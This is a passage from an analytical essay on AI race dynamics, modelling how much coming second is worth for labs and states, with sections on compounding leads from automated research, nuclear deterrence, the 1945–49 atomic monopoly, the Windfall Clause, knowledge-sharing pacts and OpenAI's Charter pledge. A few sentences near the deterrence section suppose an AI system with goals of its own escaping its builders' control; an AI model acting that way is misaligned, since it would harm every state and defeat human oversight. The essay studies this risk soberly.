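The self-reinforcing cases represent AI that does AI research. Suppose two labs are four months apart, and automating research makes progress four times as fast. In the four months before the follower automates its research, the leader does work that would have taken 16 months at the old pace. The follower can then do the same work in four months. It is still four months behind, but the gap in progress is four times as large.

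Progress accelerates over the 18 months of Gan's scenario, so a lab that follows the leader's path three months later falls further behind even though its lag in months stays the same. It is 4 percent of the path behind when it starts, and only halfway along when the leader finishes. Second place could then be worth much less if customers want the best available system. For states, a gap of that size could also affect military power.

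The lag itself grows only if the follower cannot repeat the leader's path at the same speed. That could happen if the leader keeps its best model for its own research, so that followers cannot buy access to it or train on its answers. The OECD lists selective access to the best models and self-improving AI among the ways early leaders could entrench themselves. The leader could also use its higher income to buy scarce chips before its rivals do. But a follower reaches each stage later, when chips are cheaper, and may know which methods worked.

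Sytsma's upper value of 0.50 comes from a calculation about such automation. Earlier work by Eth and Davidson suggests that software progress is now equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or a growth rate of 1.4 a year, and that automation could make it three to six times as fast. Sytsma takes a speedup of four and assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. The result is

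0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year,

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

Neither assumption about copying and quality has a firm basis in data from automated research. The model also wrongly treats the result of the calculation, which is the difference between two growth rates, as the rate at which the gap itself compounds. This matches the calculation only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model makes the lead grow more slowly than the calculation implies when the gap is smaller, and faster when it is larger.

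### Whether today's lags will last

The leading score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This may be a sign of acceleration, but because the comparison is between two kinds of model, a new training method could explain the difference without any contribution from automated research.

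The leading score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024. It rose 12 points in a year, from 147 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap between open and closed models hardly changed, from 7 points in the earlier period to 8 in early 2026. If leads had started to compound strongly by the spring of 2026, both the top score and the gap should have grown faster.

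This evidence is limited because the scores stop in May 2026 and cover only models with enough public test results, whereas a lab would see the first effects of automated research in its unreleased models. Forecasts don't settle the question either. Gan cites several forecasts of the time from automated engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

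A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable guide to how soon open models will match a system released today, but a poor guide to what second place will be worth once AI does most AI research. By then, a month may represent much more progress, and leaders may have stopped selling the models that followers learn from. The lead wouldn't necessarily be permanent, though, because followers may automate their research soon after the leader does.

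A modest chance that leads compound can make delay no longer worthwhile. Suppose β is 0.9 if followers keep catching up and 0.1 if leads compound. In the worked example, delay was worthwhile at a β above 0.775. If first place is worth the same in both cases, the average β falls below that level once the chance of compounding exceeds 16 percent. If first place is worth ten times as much when leads compound, a 2 percent chance is enough. Both figures assume that the benefit of safety work is the same whether or not leads compound. If faster progress also makes the system more dangerous, a month of safety work may prevent more harm, and delay could be worthwhile at a lower β.

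## National security for the state that arrives second

For a state, the value of second place depends mainly on whether it can still defend itself and make its own decisions. A country whose AI is a year behind may grow more slowly and sell less abroad, but it is far worse off if the leading country can use AI to invade, disarm or coerce it.

### Deploying early or waiting to learn more

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled two states competing for a strategic advantage from a powerful new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see its rival's level. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology. It can use the most capable version its knowledge allows or, from level 2 on, a weaker one it understands better. Deployment may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states,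 or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. After each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3 it can deploy without danger, so a state that waits accepts a safety delay.

The winner receives 0 and the loser −e, where e is enmity, while a disaster gives both states −1. Adding 1 to every payoff gives the same values as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, with e as the prize gap and β equal to 1 − e. Here e is always below 1, so losing is better than a disaster.

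Higher enmity makes losing worse without changing the chance that any version works or fails. It can therefore push a state toward a more dangerous version but gives it no reason to choose a safer one. When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues look at the one with the lowest risk of disaster. Higher enmity either raises that risk or leaves it unchanged.

### Why a capable laggard gambles

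Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Each time the laggard deploys, it has a 15 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. (These numbers are illustrative.) If it would otherwise be certain to lose, a win improves its payoff by e and a disaster worsens it by 1 − e. Deploying pays if

0.15e > 0.10(1 − e),

which means an e above 0.4, or a β below 0.6. A less capable laggard, with a 2 percent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, would gamble only at an e above 0.83.

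A close race can be safer than an uneven one. If the capable laggard catches up to level 2, it can build something as powerful as its old version with only a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 24 percent chance of winning. If its most powerful version would now be only slightly more likely to win but ten times as dangerous, both states prefer the safer version at an e of 0.6. When knowledge grows slowly, the race ends in disaster about 4 percent of the time if the two states are even, compared with 22 percent if the laggard is behind and gambling.

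The result reverses when enmity is lower or the laggard is weaker. The laggard then deploys only after it has caught up, so closing the gap adds a second state that takes risks.

For a leader considering a delay, the laggard's response matters as much as its speed. If the laggard is already gambling, each month of delay gives it another attempt. The leader may then deploy a riskier system to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard is too weak or too friendly to gamble, the leader can wait more safely.

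In this model, a modest safety improvement could also raise the total risk by leading states to use a version they had avoided. In one example with an e of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its chance of disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, the leader holds off while it is ahead, and both states use a weaker version if the laggard catches up.

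### When a pause is worth it for each state

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reduces each state's choice to racing or pausing. Earlier examples from this model used two equally capable states, but each state's incentives change when one has a lead.

Let s be the probability that a racing state avoids catastrophe if it wins, and let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. B measures how much racing improves a state's odds, and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build the system. Rewriting the thresholds in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* in terms of β, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

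1 − β ≤ (1 − s) / [(1 − e^(−B))L],

and should pause even against a racing rival if

1 − β ≤ (1 − s) / [s(e^B − 1)L].

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. The table uses the paper's values of 0.85 for s and 0.1 for σ, and assumes that β is the same for both states.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
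|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | β below 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.90 | never | above 0.90 |
| 73% | below 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.81 | never | above 0.81 |
| 88% | below 0.57 | never | 0.57 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |

As its lead grows, the leader has less to gain from racing and becomes willing to pause at a lower β. The laggard becomes less willing to pause, because racing while the leader pauses is its best chance to overtake. At a β of 0.7, two equal states could sustain a mutual pause if they trusted each other, but a moderate lead tempts the laggard enough to prevent one. With a large lead, the leader may pause alone.

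Greater uncertainty makes pausing less of a disadvantage. When σ is 0.1, pausing against an equally capable rival that keeps racing cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. When σ is 0.2, the chance falls only to 32 percent, and the β at which the state should pause anyway drops from 0.90 to 0.68.

The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes as signs that states see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful, which would raise β. But public concern is only indirect evidence of how governments weigh catastrophe against defeat. The model also ends the race when one state succeeds, although the loser might still build a dangerous system of its own.

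*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a worse catastrophe does not restrain a race already under way. As in the LessWrong post's model, the danger is the same whichever side wins, so a state's gain from going first depends only on the gap between the first-place and second-place payoffs. The paper sets the second-place payoff at about zero, which makes the gap as large as possible.

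The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what a pause achieves. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe, so a larger potential catastrophe strengthens the case for pausing. That reasoning applies to a government that believes its own caution would make the winning system safer. If a government expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system first whatever it does, its situation is closer to the one in the other paper.

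### The case that a state must come first

The argument for racing is that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, keep it long enough to use it, and use it against a rival that can neither deter nor disrupt the attempt. The second state keeps some of its security unless all of this is true, in which case it becomes subordinate to the first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view as a table of payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*. Two states that both hold back get 3 each, and two that both race get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because the winner may not gain a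 decisive advantage.

The numbers are meant only as a ranking, and a state that holds back alone gets the second-place payoff of 0. If that state could be sure of remaining secure, its payoff might rise above 1, and holding back would then be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did.

### Would AI give the first state decisive military power?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the leader's advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The reasoning is that enough AI systems working together could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, and a military without the resulting weapons would look obsolete against one that had them.

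*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals with cyberweapons or advanced drones while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. The difference affects β because a state facing subnuclear dominance might lose influence and disputed territory but could still protect its existence.

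Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. A state with very advanced AI might overwhelm one that has only today's systems, but not one whose AI is slightly less advanced. They also cite historical research suggesting that states take a long time to turn general-purpose technologies into military power, which still depends on having many weapons.

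The political scientist James Fearon points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. This is a good reason to expect a delay between inventing a weapon and fielding it, though the delay would shrink if robots could build the factories.

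### Would the lead last long enough to use?

A lead of months could become a gap of years if AI speeds up AI research (see the earlier section on catching up). The leader would also benefit if defenses take longer to build than new weapons. The US Navy began building its first *Columbia*-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A state that needed new submarines to restore its deterrent might get them too late.

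The strongest reason to expect a short lead is theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3. A rival that can steal the leader's model may catch up within weeks if it has enough chips and skill to use it. But AI could help companies improve their defenses, so today's poor security may not last.

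Very rapid progress also makes it more likely that nobody controls the result. A state can use a lead only if its AI systems do what it wants, and progress fast enough to create a large lead leaves little time to make those systems safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this weakens the case for racing even if an explosion of AI progress is likely.

### Would the winner use it?

A state racing to superintelligence probably already has a use for it in mind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests the goal may be enough military advantage to take over the world. It also asks what that advantage would consist of, how intelligent the AI would have to be, and whether a state could achieve the same ends with a narrower, safer capability. States that cannot answer these questions may be running a more dangerous race than their aims require.

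Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States use a healthy lead to buy time for alignment work and then oversee an international safety regime. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether using such a lead would be as easy as gaining it. They argue that the United States would first have to avoid a preventive attack by China, and then either intimidate China into accepting the regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want the regime once it no longer faced a competitor.

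Aschenbrenner's proposal is also a case for a safety delay, since a lead is useful for alignment only if the leader spends it.

The second state still cannot assume that the winner will be restrained. The winner may gain concessions through a credible threat, without attacking anyone. Whether it would make such threats depends on which state wins and who governs it, so β can differ between two rivals in the same race.

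### Could the rival deter or disrupt it?

A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine that power's ability to retaliate, as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Fearon considers the two ways to do this: destroying the rival's weapons in a first strike, or building a nearly perfect defense against them.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation in real conditions, and the defender could add decoys. If the strike depended on 1,000 independent steps that each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37 percent. Better AI could make each step more reliable, but the attacker would still have trouble knowing how reliable the whole plan was.

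The defender would have even more ways to respond to an attacker's perfect missile defense. It could use missiles that change course unpredictably, launch underwater drones near ports, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. It could guard against cyberattacks on its command systems by disconnecting them from outside networks and using printed code tables.

The opposing case is that AI might find a weakness nobody has anticipated. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a "transparent ocean" in which sensors reveal the position of every submarine. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, but his argument relies on the threatened state adapting. The most serious objection is therefore that new submarines take a long time to build, although some of his other countermeasures, such as decoys, would be much quicker.

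A state that is losing could also disrupt the leader's program through sabotage, cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using this threat as a deterrent, so that each side holds back because the other would otherwise cripple its project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this deterrence would be stable. As projects become harder to sabotage covertly, the threat would depend more on missiles. A state might also fire on a data center because it mistakenly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. Even a successful threat would only slow progress, because more efficient algorithms would eventually make large data centers unnecessary.

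Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research would be hard to justify. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. Arriving first has a lower payoff if it provokes an attack.

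Beliefs matter here as much as capabilities. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they expect AI to do. A state that fears losing its deterrent could strike early even if a disarming attack is technically impossible.

The evidence supports subnuclear dominance more than a strategic monopoly. A large AI lead could plausibly transform conventional war and cyberwar. Disarming a well-prepared nuclear power would require much more to go right, and nobody has shown how AI would do it. Second place is therefore far from ruinous for such a power, but this is little reassurance to a state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

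### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The Soviet test was the ninth nuclear explosion and the first that was not American, according to a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010).

American power in those four years was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter in a book about states that confront nuclear-armed rivals without nuclear weapons of their own, gives the size of the US arsenal:

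| Year | US nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 took almost two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack after taking over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, no crew hit its target.

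The Soviet Union's army was also a deterrent. It had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilizing, while the United States had the equivalent of two in Germany. American planners estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months. They expected to respond with atomic bombing but did not think it would win the war by itself.

The first-place state, the United States, still gained something. Soviet leaders dropped their request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew their troops from Iran in 1946 and stopped pressing Turkey for control of its straits. In June 1948 they cut the land routes to the western-occupied parts of Berlin, but when the Americans got around the blockade, the Soviets accepted defeat rather than escalate. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of American bombs, but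 says there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin.

The American nuclear monopoly did not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or stop its atomic program. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the United States kept its lead in numbers and capability through the 1950s, even after the Soviet test in 1949, and lost much of it only from the early 1960s. After that, each side could destroy the other even if it was attacked first.

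Arriving four years late eventually left the Soviet Union nearly as safe from attack as arriving first would have. But it took more than a decade after its first nuclear test to reach that position, and in the meantime it had less room to challenge the United States.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A state that builds atomic bombs second can still destroy cities with them. The Soviet Union could deter the United States without having better bombs, as long as enough of its own would survive an attack and reach their targets. With AI, there may be no level of capability that is enough to deter a more advanced rival. If a better system can reliably defeat a slightly worse one in cyberwar, for example, a follower could match the leader's old system and still be defenseless against its new one.

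Slow bomb production also limited the American nuclear monopoly, whereas a state can copy a finished AI system onto as many suitable chips as it has. Software weapons could therefore spread through a military much faster than bombs did, though drones and missiles would still require factories.

In another respect, the nuclear case makes second place look more dangerous than it would be in an AI race. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons when it first faced a nuclear-armed United States. China and the United States already have nuclear arsenals, so the loser of an AI race between them would start with the kind of deterrent that the Soviet Union took years to build.

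States would also find it harder to tell who was ahead in an AI race than in the nuclear arms race. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains that guesses about how soon other countries would get the bomb were a crucial influence on US policy during the American nuclear monopoly. The 1949 test showed that the Soviet Union had it. AI capabilities are difficult to count or measure, so Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to disagree about the balance of power, which could lead both to think they would win a war.

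Finally, an AI system, unlike an atomic bomb, may have goals of its own, and the state that wins the race may lose control of the system it built. The harm would then reach the losing state as well. Its security would depend on how careful the winner had been, and deterring the winning government would not help.

### How secure deterrence raises β

Fearon uses North Korea as an example of how a deterrent can help a much weaker state. Its population is 7 percent of the United States' and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Now its nuclear forces make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the United States, despite its huge advantage in weapons and wealth, has not persuaded it to give them up.

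Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, an intense conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state defending its existence will usually bid higher than one seeking an advantage. Nuclear weapons therefore protect the second state less in conflicts over disputed or distant territory, which it may care about no more than the first state does.

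A simple calculation shows how this affects the price of delay. Suppose second place is worth 90 percent of first place if deterrence holds and 20 percent if it fails. If h is the probability that it holds, then

β = 0.9h + 0.2(1 − h).

With a rival whose hazard of arriving is 5 percent a month, the first month of delay has the following price, before discounting:

| Chance that deterrence holds (h) | β | Price of the first month |
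|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.5% of V1 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 2.25% |
| 0% | 0.20 | 4% |

In the moratorium model, a mutual pause between two equally capable states can be stable at a β of 0.61, which requires only about a 59 percent chance that deterrence holds. A state would need to be almost certain of its deterrent to pause while its rival races. Doubts about deterrence therefore make a state depend more on its rival's restraint, even when those doubts are small enough for a mutual pause to be stable.

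Some ways of protecting a deterrent are more dangerous than others. Adding decoys or isolating command systems raises β with little added danger. Hiding bombs in a rival's cities, or programming missiles so that they cannot be recalled, might also preserve the ability to retaliate, but would increase the risk of theft, accident or unintended war. Fearon points to Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, as an existing response to worries about missile defense. An AI leader that threatens its rival's deterrent may therefore end up facing a more dangerous arsenal.

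### If deterrence does not hold

A second state without a reliable deterrent may still have some protection. It may be able to inflict serious losses on an attacker if its own AI is close enough to the leader's, it may be able to steal the leader's model, and it may have allies whose deterrents still work. The leader may also prefer trade and limited concessions to the trouble of ruling a hostile country. These protections are weaker than a secure nuclear force because most depend on the size of the lead or the leader's intentions.

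If they all fail, the state loses its independence, but many of its people may survive and live reasonably well. β is then low but above zero, because catastrophe would be worse. Governments do not always rank the outcomes this way. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", as Rendall and colleagues note. It also warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. A leader who sees no difference between subordination and catastrophe has a β of 0. In the moratorium model with the numbers above, two states with such leaders race whether they are level or one is far ahead.

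## Agreements that raise the payoff to coming second

Racers can agree to narrow the gap between the first and second prizes. A company can promise to give away part of its profits if it wins, the leader can share technology with a rival that stops racing, or a company that falls behind can join the leader. These arrangements are meant to make second place more attractive, so that a company loses less by delaying for safety. Their success depends on whether racers believe the promises and whether the better second prize attracts new racers.

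### Giving away the windfall

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. Companies that sign it commit to donating a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Its original purpose was to spread the wealth more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race and finds that it can also make companies more careful.

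In that race, a team receives 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 in a disaster. Suppose the winner now gives away a share τ of its prize. The money goes to good causes and not to the losers, so it helps a loser only if the loser values those causes. The model measures this with "donation enmity", written here as z. It is 0 if a firm values donated profits as highly as profits it keeps, and 1 if it finds the donation no better than a disaster. After a safe finish, the winner's payoff is

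1 − τz

and a loser's payoff is

1 − τz − (1 − τ)e.

The prize gap has shrunk from e to (1 − τ)e. Dividing the gap by the winner's payoff gives the effective enmity,

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τz),

and β is 1 minus this. If z is 1, the pledge shrinks both payoffs in the same proportion and β stays where it was. Firms must therefore care about the causes for the pledge to have any effect on safety.

The table applies the formula, with an assumed z of 0.4, to the earlier winner-take-all race in which the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by 0.2.

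| Share pledged (τ) | β | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 87% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Pledging 87 percent of the prize to the runner-up more than triples the leader's expected payoff, because without the pledge there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. But pledging half the prize only lowers that chance to 68 percent, so a modest pledge would do little to reduce the risk in a race this close.

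Companies may accept such a large pledge more easily while the windfall seems unlikely, because they then give up little expected income.

### Who would sign, and who would want to leave

If every firm pledges its whole prize before anyone knows who is ahead, nobody has a reason to cut safety and each firm gets 1 − z for certain. A firm gains by signing if this exceeds its expected payoff from the race, so firms are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous. In the race between two evenly matched firms with a 67 percent risk of disaster, a full pledge benefits each firm if z is below 0.83. With five firms and an 83 percent risk, the limit rises to 0.97. When enmity is only 0.1 and the risk is 10 percent, z must be below 0.14.

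The model assumes the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. This condition prevents a firm from benefiting from its rivals' pledges without signing, but it also lets any single firm block the agreement.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that firms would not want to abandon an early pledge once they learned their positions. Its payoffs don't support this for a leader that is well ahead. With a z of 0.4, a full pledge gives the leader a payoff of 0.6, so a leader that could reach a safety level above 0.6 without the pledge does better by leaving. This happens 72 percent of the time in the paper's main example, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, compared with 16 percent in the more dangerous winner-take-all race with capabilities between 0 and 1.

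A smaller pledge could keep such a leader in the agreement. If the leader would reach a safety level of 0.8 on its own, pledging 29 percent of the prize is enough for total safety and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.88. The firms would have to renegotiate during the race, which is left to future work.

### Sharing knowledge with a rival that stops racing

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the lagging state gives up one powerful technology and the leading state shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

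In the model, research produces a series of useful discoveries, each with a small chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a permanent income, and the loser bears a lasting cost. The states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, and the leader keeps the full benefit of any discovery only it has. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states.

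Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If either state breaks the pact, both return to the race permanently.

The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets new technology without paying for research. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting. The gap between the final prizes is as large as before, so the pact raises the second-place payoff only through what the laggard earns during the race. A leader considering a safety delay benefits because the laggard has no chance of finishing while the pact holds. Stafford and Trager expect this to reduce the pressure to cut corners, although their model does not include spending on safety.

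### Why the gap between the rivals matters

A pact is self-enforcing if each state expects to do worse by returning to the race. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, this holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of overtaking the leader is too good to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader will probably win anyway, so it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

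This pattern appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching no matter how far behind it fell. If they are worth too little for that, a laggard that is far enough behind either accepts a pact or drops out without one. If they are worth too much, a pact is impossible however large the gap is.

Narrowing the difference between winning and losing can prevent a pact to share knowledge. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's lasting penalty from 4 to 1 per period in the same example, the laggard would accept a pact however far behind it is, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to share. An agreement to make losing less harmful could therefore undermine an agreement to share knowledge during the race.

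The leader could pay the laggard in cash instead, but the gap would then grow because the laggard would neither do research nor receive technology. Once the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or break it early. A single payment at the start fails too, because the laggard can take the money and continue to race. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to comply. But cash is sometimes better, and in some cases in the model, only a cash deal works.

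Some pacts last even when one side cannot observe the other. A laggard that researches in secret pays for the work and risks an accident that would reveal it, so cheating may not be worthwhile if the breakthrough is far away. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them one at a time on a fixed schedule. Such a pact may collapse through bad luck if the leader has found nothing new and has nothing left to share when the next date arrives.

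### The nuclear precedent

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries objected to giving up the bomb for nothing, and several of them could have built one within a decade. The superpowers then added promises to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968. According to Stafford and Trager, about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

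It is uncertain how much of this restraint the bargain explains. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping members and also shared technology with countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over the countries without weapons. Some studies they cite find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely. Protection by nuclear-armed allies gave many countries a separate reason not to build their own weapons.

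### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A company that falls behind could also stop racing and help the leader. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI promised to do this in its April 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

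The Charter also says that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. For somebody who cares only about that mission, β is close to 1 as long as the leader is safe. The same isn't true for shareholders, because the Charter mentions no payment for stepping aside. Whether OpenAI keeps the pledge therefore depends on who decides and what they care about.

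The pledge's standing in 2026 is unclear. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. Two states attached conditions to the change. The agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and Delaware News (2025) reported a matching commitment. But according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the change, the pledge does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

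In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that they no longer mention stepping aside. Altman instead expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than a promise to stop competing, but the new principles did not formally cancel the old pledge, which was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in late June.

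Even a binding pledge might never take effect, because it applies only if another project gets close first. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were less than three months apart in April 2026, so each company could reasonably believe that it would finish first. OpenAI could also decide that the leader was not careful enough to deserve help. Joining forces is also risky because it reduces competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, says helps prevent a concentration of power.

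### A better second prize may attract more racers

Both formal models fix the number of racers, so neither can show whether an agreement would attract new ones. Contest theory, which studies how prizes affect effort, suggests it could.

Suppose each team pays 12 to enter a contest and then buys research at 1 a unit. Its chance of winning the first prize equals its share of all the research, and the remaining teams then compete for the second prize in the same way. Teams enter as long as they expect to cover their costs. The last column of the table below compares the cost of delay with that in the winner-take-all contest, assuming that a rival's hazard is proportional to its research.

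| First prize | Second prize | Teams | Research per team | Relative price of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| 100 | 50, no new entrants allowed | 2 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 4 | 24 | 1.44 |
| 67 | 33 | 3 | 16.7 | 0.67 |

With the number of teams fixed, a second prize of 50 cuts the price of delay by three quarters. If new teams can enter, two do, and the price of delay rises above its level in the winner-take-all contest. If the second prize instead comes out of the first, as in the last row, one new team enters, but the price of delay still falls by a third.

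In Hill and Stein's model of scientific races, entry never fully offsets the benefit of a larger second prize, but each scientist in the model faces at most one competitor. The risk that entry cancels the benefit is greater when several newcomers can enter at once.

The Windfall Clause largely avoids this problem because its money comes from the winner's prize, and a company that never raced benefits from the donations as much as one that raced and lost. A knowledge-sharing pact is more likely to have the problem. A leader may share only with rivals that threaten to catch up, which gives other states a reason to start a program and become a threat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces that incentive by promising peaceful technology to every member, including those that never had a weapons program.

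### A share may reward a careless follower

A windfall pledge would benefit a runner-up that cut corners as much as a careful one. The 2021 model cannot capture this problem, because in that model only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

An agreement could make payments only to companies that pass an outside safety audit. A company that expected to come second would then take the required precautions if they cost less than its share. Even an unconditional share gives a follower more to lose in a catastrophe, so it should make the follower somewhat more careful. But it would also give a reckless company more money to spend.

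Stafford and Trager model a pact that forbids the laggard from doing research and ends if an accident exposes secret research. They also assume that technology the leader has already tested is safe for the laggard to use, which may be wrong if the laggard has weaker safeguards or wants to use it differently.

### Pledges may fail when the sums become large

A company about to make enormous profits has the strongest reason to break a promise to give them away. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that it might also have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The 2021 paper discusses this possibility but does not model it.

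A pledge has less effect during the race if the racers doubt that the winner will honor it. If they all think there is an even chance that the winner will honor a pledge of 87 percent, they will behave as if the pledge were 43 percent. In the race from the first table, this would lower the leader's safety level from 1 to 0.29.

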